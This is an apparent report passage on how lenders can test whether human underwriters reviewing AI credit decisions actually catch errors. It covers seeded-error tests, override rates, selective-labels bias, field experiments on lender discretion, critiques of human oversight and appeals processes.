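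The checker may do less well on omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, and together the systems caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that criticised everything could have scored well.

### Who has published such a test

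No lender, wealth manager or financial supervisor appears to have published a seeded-error test of its own professional reviewers. The FCA's trial tested members of the public, and the ICO only suggests that firms use mystery shopping. Firms may run such tests privately, but they have a reason not to publish the results, because a lender that reported 70% detection would be telling refused applicants that its underwriters miss three errors in ten.

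Ren and colleagues come closest to testing whether real loan reviewers detect errors. They took 47 genuine financial documents, used AI to change the names and account details, and made three packages for fictitious applicants. Each reviewer checked one package as in ordinary loan processing, without being told about the changes. The reviewers identified an alteration in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%).

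The forgeries still contained clues. When an account number differed within one document, reviewers noticed in 9 of 23 cases. When the only clue was a mismatch between documents, they noticed in 5 of 78. When they complained about a document's appearance, they never identified a real edit. This suggests that lenders should give underwriters software that compares names and numbers across the whole file.

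But the 10.6% isn't a detection rate for underwriters in general. It comes from only three reviewers, who earned $25 or $30 each, and nobody recorded how long they spent. Every document was forged, so the study can't provide a false alarm rate or d′. The reviewers had no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so the study didn't test automation bias. The researchers work for a company that sells tools for detecting forged documents.

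A medical study provides a closer test of reviewing AI-written text. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They missed most of the errors even though they were qualified professionals and errors were far more common than most firms would expect in live work.

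AI companies have a similar gap. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that they publish the share of deliberately planted flaws that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss, and reports that nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

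## Reading the records of live reviews

A lender that has never tested its underwriters with planted errors still has years of records showing how often they override the model, how long they keep each file open, what reasons they write down, which applicants complain and which loans go bad. Some of these records can show that a review was worthless, but they are much weaker evidence that a review worked.

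### Override rates

If 20 of 1,000 model outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides those 20 and accepts the rest. A reviewer who overrides 2% of the outputs at random, without reading the files, also makes 20 overrides. Since only 2% of the outputs are wrong, she catches an average of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 errors, and her other 19.6 overrides turn correct outputs into wrong ones.

| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
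|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 0.4 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 19.6 |
| Errors after review | 0 | 39.2 |

Both have an override rate of 2%, so a manager who sees only the rate can't tell them apart.

The override rate limits how many errors a reviewer can have corrected. A reviewer who overrode 5 of 1,000 outputs corrected at most 5 errors. If the lender knows from carefully checking a sample that about 20 in 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer caught at most about 25% of the errors. The override rate can therefore reveal a poor review when it is low, but it can't prove that a review was good.

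Something similar happened with real loan applications. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had loan evaluators work with an algorithm and showed only some of them its reasons. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the reasons didn't substantially change how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more effective. Override rates alone would not have shown this improvement.

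### Time, reasons, complaints and defaults

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The most errors the reviewer can have corrected | Whether the overrides were right |
| Time per file and documents opened | That a check didn't happen | That the reviewer noticed what was in the documents |
| Written reasons | What information the reviewer says she used | Whether it changed her decision |
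| Complaints and appeals | Some wrong refusals | Wrong approvals, and refusals that nobody contests |
| Later defaults | How approved loans turned out | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |

Records of how long each file was open are most useful for ruling things out. If the underwriter never opened the plumber's tax return, she didn't compare it with the memo. But a file that was open for twenty-four minutes wasn't necessarily read for that long, because she may have been away from her desk for twenty of them.

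Some evidence suggests that written reasons reflect real work. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that requires its loan officers to record the reasons for their decisions. The researchers estimated how much more profit each decision earned than the AI's recommendation would have. Officers added 0.37 percentage points more, as a share of the loan, in the quarter of cases with the longest comments. But the added profit had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across loans, so a reader can tell almost nothing about a single decision from the length of its comment.

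A comment's content is more useful than its length. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The AI probably didn't know this, and a second officer could check it. But if the company started rewarding long comments, officers could have a language model write them.

Almost all complaints come from applicants who were refused, because someone who wrongly receives a loan has no reason to object. Even a wrongly refused applicant may not complain unless the notice mentions something they know to be false.

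Defaults are a slow and noisy measure of a reviewer's judgment. Suppose an underwriter approves applicants to whom the model gives an 8% chance of default, and chooses so well that only 4% default. The lender would need about 300 such loans to have an 80% chance of confirming that her choices improve on the model's predictions, and would then have to wait to see which borrowers defaulted.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

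However long a lender waits, it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, calls this a *selective labels* problem, meaning that the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

This can make a bad reviewer look careful. Suppose the model recommends approving 1,000 people whose odds of repayment are 30 to 1, and an underwriter refuses 100 of them at random. The number of defaults falls from about 32 to 29. At £6,000 per default, she appears to have saved the lender £19,000. But about 97 of the people she refused would have repaid, earning the lender £39,000, and no report includes that figure.

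The reviewer knows that she can get into trouble for approving a loan that goes bad, but not for refusing a good borrower. Her name is on the bad loan, and nobody can tell which of the applicants she refused would have repaid.

### Recovering the outcomes, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants whom underwriters refuse. If these applicants repay as well as other approved applicants with similar scores, the underwriters' refusals add nothing beyond the scores. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes the same remedy for models, which can then learn from people who would otherwise be missing from their future training data.

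Random approval costs money, and the amount depends on the applicants' scores. Applicants with the plumber's score of 572 have odds of repaying of about 11 to 1, and each loan to them loses an average of £133. Two hundred such loans would lose about £27,000 and produce about 17 defaults. From those results, the lender could estimate the true default rate at between 5% and 13%. At a score of 540, the average loss would be £947 per loan, about seven times as much.

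*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) therefore limits random approvals to applicants who fall between clear acceptance and clear rejection. One version considers only applicants whose estimated chance of repayment might fall on either side of the cut-off, and stops when the budget runs out. But a lender that limits random approvals this way learns nothing about the applicants it refuses automatically, such as the one who scored 555 because of a stranger's default.

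Random loans can also harm borrowers. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* points out that people may take a loan offer as a sign that they can afford it, then default and damage their credit records. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive requires that borrowers be likely to repay, which probably rules out random loans to people well below the cut-off.

A cheaper method is to compare lenient reviewers with strict ones. This works if the lender assigns files at random, because each reviewer then gets a similar mix of applicants. The outcomes of the extra applicants whom a lenient reviewer approves show how some of a strict reviewer's refusals would have turned out. The companies studied by Chen and colleagues and by Wang, in World Economic Forum (2014), assigned files at random.

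| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Approved | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Defaults | 56 | 36 | 20 |

The extra 100 loans have a default rate of 20%, so the strict reviewer was right to refuse them, given the figures for the plumber's lender. The method needs thousands of files but no experimental loans. It assumes that the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one approves, which is false if they disagree about what makes a good borrower. It also provides no information about people whom both would refuse.

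Independent re-review tests whether a decision follows from the documents and the lender's rules. A second underwriter decides the case without seeing the first one's decision, and the two decisions are compared. At twelve minutes each, she could re-review all 20 overrides from the earlier example in four hours, and the results would easily distinguish the perfect reviewer from the random one.

She also has to check accepted outputs to find the errors that the first underwriter missed, and this takes much longer because errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the lender must re-review about 1,500 files to find 30 errors. That takes 300 hours and costs £9,000 at £30 an hour. If the first underwriter had corrected 24 of those 30, the estimated detection rate would be 80%. The true rate is probably lower, because both underwriters will have missed some errors that are hard for anyone to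 see. A seeded-error test avoids that problem, but only for the kinds of error that the testers think to plant.

### Where discretion improved lending

Several researchers have measured what happens when people at real lenders can depart from a model's recommendation. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. All used the same platform, which scored customers and recommended credit limits. Half received a slider to adjust the recommendation using their own expertise and private information.

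Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider. The gain came mainly from customers that were private firms without social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the others when their customers were publicly listed companies or private firms that used social media. This fits the idea that a person helps most when she has information the model lacks.

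Suppliers with the slider did worse on customers that many suppliers were competing for. Their orders also grew much more, so they may have accepted more risk to win sales. A log would show such an override as a credit mistake, even if the supplier chose it deliberately and profited from it.

Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. The platform didn't save the slider adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from how much each supplier lent. Costello sits on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

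Later experiments suggest that the information on the screen also matters. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators and the algorithm made better loan decisions together than either did alone. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. According to Lu, the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals.

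Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had both extensive information about applicants and the machine's explanations significantly reduced defaults compared with machine-only decisions. Evaluators who had only one of the two did not improve on the machine. The combination also narrowed gender gaps. These results are more favourable to explanations than those of the FCA's online trial, perhaps because the evaluators had more information to check the explanations against.

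Reviewers can add to an algorithm's assessment of risk even without new information. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) examines loans from 2007 to 2020 on LendingClub, an American lending platform. After its algorithm had set interest rates, the platform sent some randomly chosen borrowers to human reviewers. The reviewed borrowers paid higher rates than others with identical recorded credit profiles, and the increases predicted default beyond what the algorithm had predicted. The analysis suggests that reviewers had spotted riskier borrowers, and that the higher rates did not themselves cause most of the extra defaults. Reviewers may still have raised rates too much, even for borrowers they correctly identified as riskier.

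### Where discretion cost money or introduced bias

The Chinese study found mixed results within one company. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, each after an AI recommendation and an online interview of about half an hour. The AI had advised against 61% of these loans. On average, the officers' decisions earned 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But for about 43% of the loans, the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit.

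Officers earned 9% more profit on average, but they approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended, so each yuan of approved credit earned less. The profit estimate also assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms. Defaults were too rare for the researchers to study separately, partly because the company pursues debts aggressively, sometimes through borrowers' relatives. Privacy law prevented the company from keeping records of refused applicants.

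The study is more informative about when officers did badly. Their contribution was 1 percentage point of the loan amount lower when they shared a home town with the borrower, 0.7 points lower when they were behind their colleagues in approvals, and 0.2 points lower in the busiest hours. In July 2024 the company began giving default rates as much weight as the number of approvals when evaluating officers. The home-town effect then faded, but the losses in busy hours became clearer.

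Officers who asked for information that the AI had already processed, such as financial statements, contributed about 0.5 points less, which seems to count against checking documents. The researchers interpret these requests as distrust of the AI. Officers may instead have asked for documents when a case looked doubtful, and any loans they refused because of those documents aren't in the data. The effect was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

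Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a larger experiment in which an American car lender randomly sent about 2 million applications either to human underwriters or to an automated system, which the underwriters could not override. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. The gap was wider for complex loans.

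The gap was also wider just below the lender's loan-to-value limit. High-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and paid a higher rate. Human underwriters approved unusually risky borrowers just under that limit, on cheaper terms. After three years, the default rate in that range was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters' loans. The researchers suspect that underwriters were trying to win business from car dealers, who could take their customers to another lender.

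Discretion can also favour one group over another. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Evaluation Bias in Micro-Lending*, studied an Asian company whose evaluators worked without AI. For one month, the company approved every applicant, which let the researchers see who would repay. This was expensive, but easier to afford because loans averaged only about $450. The researchers estimated that evaluators' usual standards would have approved good female borrowers 14 percentage points more often than good male ones. Removing the evaluators' gender bias in a simulation cut the gap to 5 points and raised profit by about 2%.

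Overrides can make a decision more biased than the original recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. In lending, the main concern in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) is that lenders will refuse applicants when the model leans towards approval without much confidence. If this happens more often to one ethnic group, its members would have been better off without the reviewer. The allegations that Earnest's underwriters overrode prices and refusals without a consistent policy show why a lender should record the direction of each override as well as the total number of overrides.

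### Signs of a review in name only

Each of these patterns would justify a closer look, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer almost never overrides | The model is right about nearly all the files she gets | Re-review a random sample of accepted outputs |
| Reviews are too short for a document check | The files are simple, or she read the documents outside the system | See which documents she opened, and ask her to walk through a recent case |
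| Different applicants get identical reasons | They were refused for the same standard reason | Compare the reasons with the facts in each file |
| Decisions speed up when the queue is long | Easy cases arrive at busy times | Compare files of similar difficulty |
| Nearly all overrides go in one direction | The model is too strict or too generous | Have validators compare its predictions with repayment |
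| Approvals cluster just inside a policy limit | Applicants reduced their loans to qualify | Compare their terms and defaults with those of loans further from the limit |
| One group gets more unfavourable overrides | Its files contain more errors that favour the applicant | Re-review the files without names or other clues to group membership |
| Two reviewers have very different override rates | They handle different kinds of loan | Assign files at random for a month |
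| Applicants rarely win appeals | The original decisions were right | Give a sample of appeals to someone who hasn't seen the first decision |

Several signs together are harder to explain innocently than one alone. An underwriter might accept every output because the model is accurate, and finish her reviews in two minutes because the files are simple. Neither reason would explain why she approved the bakery loan without opening the accounts that showed a lower profit than the memo.

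A lender shouldn't turn these signs into targets. If it required underwriters to override at least 2% of outputs, the random reviewer would meet the target while nearly doubling the number of errors.

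## What to do when reviewers cannot catch the errors

Suppose a lender's underwriters took the seeded-error test described earlier and caught every wrong figure but only 4 of 15 omissions. Their review leaves 55 errors in every 1,000 decisions, compared with 20 without review. How the lender should fix this depends on why the underwriters missed the omissions.

An easy way to find out why reviewers miss omissions is to give them a few dozen new test files with every document attached and no time limit. If they now find most of the omissions, their working conditions were the problem. If they still miss them, extra time won't help much.

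Meanwhile, the lender should recheck recent decisions for the errors its underwriters tend to miss, because those errors may already have harmed real applicants. It also needs to contain the problem. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that an industry group advising the Bank and the FCA has proposed four steps for AI failures: identify the type of failure, find the signals that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance. Choosing controls in advance is worthwhile because a lender that hasn't decided who may suspend a model will probably leave it running while managers argue.

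### Six options after a failed test

| Option | What it addresses | Main cost | What could show it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain or reorganise the reviewers | Errors that are visible in the file but overlooked | Staff time and slower decisions | A new test with more errors caught and no rise in false alarms |
| Send reviewers only selected cases | Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | Errors in the other cases get through | Fewer errors overall, counting a rechecked sample of the other cases |
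| Check data automatically | Wrong input data and simple policy breaches | Building the checks and clearing false alerts | Planted errors run through the software |
| Use a simpler model | Faulty logic | Possibly less accurate scores | Fewer errors from model and reviewers together on the same files |
| Treat the decision as automated | Wrongful reversals and misleading records of human review | Legal safeguards and a properly staffed appeals team | Fewer errors overall, and planted errors corrected on appeal |
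| Stop using the system | Errors that no available check catches | Slower decisions, plus the replacement's own errors | A replacement that makes fewer errors on the same files |

Training could teach underwriters to read the bakery's file before the memo. To test whether the training worked, the lender needs new cases, because underwriters will remember the hotel's email. If training raised the detection of omissions from 27% to 60%, the lender would need about 35 planted omissions before the training and 35 after it for an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. It should also repeat the test some months later, in case underwriters return to their old habits.

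Selecting which cases to review can reduce errors even if the underwriters get no better at catching them. Suppose the lender can flag 100 of every 1,000 outputs, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors. At their test rates of 70% detection and 5% false alarms, the underwriters would correct about 8 of the 12 errors and wrongly change about 4 of the 88 correct outputs. With the 4 errors they missed and the 8 outside the flagged group, about 16 outputs would be wrong, down from 20. The underwriters would also have ten times as long for each file.

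A good signal for when to bring in a person is hard to find. The FSB suggests doing so when the model's confidence is low, but in Cau and Spano's loan experiment the model's confidence was high for two of its three wrong recommendations. A better signal may be a conflict between two documents, or a letter from the applicant about something the model has no input for.

### Changing the system instead of the reviewers

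These underwriters caught every wrong figure in the test, so automatic data checks wouldn't raise their detection rate much. The checks would still save time. Comparing income with the tax return and confirming that credit-file entries belong to the applicant take six of the twelve minutes in a full document check. If software did both, an underwriter could fully check 80 files a day instead of 40.

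Software can also check the applications that the lender refuses automatically, without an underwriter seeing them, including the one with the stranger's default. Clearing false alerts takes little time. If the software wrongly flags 3% of files and each alert takes three minutes, the lender spends 90 minutes per 1,000 files. But if the software compares two copies of the same bad scan, it will find no difference and miss the error.

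A wealth manager could use similar checks. The client who plans to stop work in two years wrote on the questionnaire that she wouldn't need her money for more than ten years. A simple rule could flag that combination before an adviser reads the letter.

A simpler model makes faulty logic easier to see, but it can introduce new mistakes. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives the example of a self-employed worker who has an uneven income but keeps a cash reserve and meets every commitment. A traditional model may give higher scores to applicants with fixed salaries, while a machine-learning model could take this worker's resilience into account. Part of that advantage comes from the bank data, however, and a lender can add cash reserves to an ordinary scorecard. A firm that buys its model may not be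 able to choose a simpler one. The FSB therefore suggests checking before purchase whether people can oversee the system effectively, and including audit and termination rights in the contract.

In this example, treating the decision as automated cuts the errors from 55 to 20 per 1,000. The lender also stops telling applicants that a person decided when nobody really did. It must then provide the safeguards for automated decisions, and in the EU it needs a legal ground for making them. From December 2027, the AI Act will still require people to oversee credit-scoring systems, although it doesn't expressly require someone to approve each refusal.

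Stopping use of the system is the right choice if the remaining errors are serious and nothing else catches them. But human underwriters make mistakes too, and in the American car-loan experiment their loans defaulted more often than the machine's. The lender's staff may also have lost the ability to decide unaided. The FSB's final report lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT. A partial stop is often more sensible, such as keeping the score but dropping the AI-written memo, or suspending the model only for self-employed applicants.

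The lender in this example should probably automate the data checks, give underwriters the flagged files with all the documents, and treat decisions on the other files as automated. If a lender's underwriters missed wrong figures because they never saw the tax returns, the lender should first give them the returns.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Each of these options comes after the firm has adopted the system. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, wants institutions to face the problem earlier. Green (2021) examines policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues from the evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies rely on.

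If that is right, the policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can defend its use of a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the employee who has the final say, which makes the system look legitimate without fixing it. When the algorithm later causes harm, much of the blame shifts from the agency and the vendor to that employee.

The same could happen at the lender where an underwriter reviews 120 files a day. Managers can assure the board that a person approves every refusal, and blame the underwriter when she fails to notice a misread profit figure. She signed the refusal, but someone else set the four-minute limit and kept the bank statements off her screen. Green, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), has made a similar point about the people who oversee Google's email filters, who "have many cases to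 review" on a tight schedule.

Green sees limits to how much training can help and proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. This may lead to the conclusion that the agency should either automate the decision fully or not use the algorithm. Second, the public must be able to review the justification, and the agency can't adopt the system without democratic approval.

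A lender can adopt the first stage fairly easily by running the seeded-error test before launch. If its underwriters caught 4 of 15 omissions, the lender could not present their review to the board as a safeguard against omissions, though it might still launch if it had another safeguard. The second stage has no close equivalent in a private firm, because the board benefits from approving a profitable system and applicants have no vote. A supervisor who could see the test results before launch would be a partial substitute.

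A test before launch also measures reviewers while the system is new and they are probably alert. The firm would have to keep testing them for its justification to remain valid.

### Reasons to keep people involved

People can notice circumstances that a system's designers never anticipated, such as the plumber's hospital stay, and Green's own paper makes this case for discretion. But the studies of real lenders found that discretion helped in some cases and cost money in others. The argument therefore supports sending people the unusual cases and letting them gather new facts, though it does little to justify having them sign every refusal.

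Applicants may also value being heard, whether or not it changes the result. A plumber who has explained the hospital stay to someone may find a refusal easier to accept than one who received an automatic letter. An underwriter who reads only a memo hasn't heard the applicant, so to offer a hearing, the lender has to let the applicant speak to an employee who can change the decision. If the employee can't change it, the lender has misled the applicant about the purpose of the conversation.

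Someone also has to answer for a wrong decision, and software can't. In International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026), three partners at the consultancy Grant Thornton write that firms can outsource technology but "cannot outsource accountability", and point out that UK rules already place clear responsibilities on senior managers. This reply is compatible with Green's argument if the person who answers is the executive who approved the system and set the caseload, but it fails if the firm names only the underwriter as accountable.

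### What officials would put in place of case-by-case review

The Bank of England and FSB executives whose doubts Alexander reported in May 2026 also considered accountability for the whole process more important than having a human in the loop. The following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in *Agents of change*, a speech on financial stability, that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed, but didn't describe them in detail.

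People in the industry have similar doubts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that participants thought the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several also expected that the traditional way of validating models, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would become unsustainable. In June, members of the AI consortium said that firms widely rely on a human in the loop, but that this isn't practical everywhere. They suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected data to see how its systems respond. These are the members' own views and don't indicate future policy.

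The FSB's June draft is more specific about alternatives. People can respond to alerts from monitoring software, set limits on what an AI system may do, or shut it down. They can shut it down gradually, moving its work back to people. The draft also suggests defining triggers for switching from one form of oversight to another. For example, a lender could decide that if applicants win more than 30% of appeals against one type of refusal, underwriters will review every refusal of that type until someone finds the cause.

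These proposals only partly fit credit decisions. Breeden was talking about agents that trade and make payments, and a person may be too slow to approve each of their actions. An American lender has 30 days to decide on a loan application, which is enough time for a review if the lender is willing to pay for one. Its best reason for dropping the review is therefore that the reviewers don't catch enough errors.

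Reviewers who check overall results instead of single cases will also miss rare mistakes, such as a stranger's default on an applicant's credit file, because these don't show up in the totals. Software can find some of them by comparing names, addresses and dates of birth. For others, only the applicant knows the entry is wrong.

### The applicant as a checker

Applicants know more than any underwriter about some errors and almost nothing about others. The plumber knows what the business earned, but can't tell whether the model puts too much weight on irregular income. The FSB gives the example of a customer who appeals an AI-enabled loan refusal because they suspect it was biased, but bias is among the errors a single applicant is least able to detect. Hardly anyone objects to getting a loan, so a lender that relies on applicants to report errors still needs its own checks for wrongful approvals.

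People can find many errors if someone helps them look. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had researchers take 1,001 consumers through their credit files. About 26% found an error that might affect their credit. About four in five of those who disputed an error got a change to at least one file, and 13% of all participants saw a credit score change. These figures are old and cover credit files, not lending decisions. A change also doesn't prove that the entry was wrong, since a bureau may remove an entry that nobody confirms. Still, the results suggest that applicants could find many errors, though most refused applicants don't have a researcher to help them.

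Appeals can have a high success rate even when few errors are appealed. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people. 500 of them can tell from the refusal letter that something is wrong, 100 of those contest the decision, and 80 win. The success rate on appeal is 80%, but only 8% of the wrongful refusals are corrected.

| Change to the process | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 80 of 1,000 |
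| Every justified appeal succeeds | 100 of 1,000 |
| Twice as many people recognise the error | 160 of 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a lender shouldn't judge its appeals process by the 80% success rate alone. That rate also doesn't measure how many refusals are wrong overall, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. To estimate the overall error rate, the lender has to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody contested.

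Applicants have many reasons not to contest a wrong refusal. The letter may give a reason that sounds plausible, such as "excessive obligations in relation to income", without showing the misread figure behind it. An applicant who needs a van next week may find it quicker to try another lender. Others don't know they can object, lack the documents, or assume that the computer is right. For a small loan, the effort may not be worthwhile, especially if the case could take as long as CK's.

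The lender can remove some of these obstacles by showing the plumber the main facts it has recorded before it calculates the score: "Annual profit: £13,000. Is this correct?" The plumber would see the mistake in seconds, without knowing anything about the model or the law. Some applicants will exaggerate, so the lender should ask for a supporting document before it accepts a change. A wealth manager could likewise ask the retirement client to confirm that she won't need her savings for more than ten years.

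The lender could test whether this works by showing the recorded facts to a randomly chosen half of its applicants and counting the corrections confirmed by documents in each half. It could test the appeals team separately by sending it invented appeals in which the applicant is clearly right and counting how many succeed.
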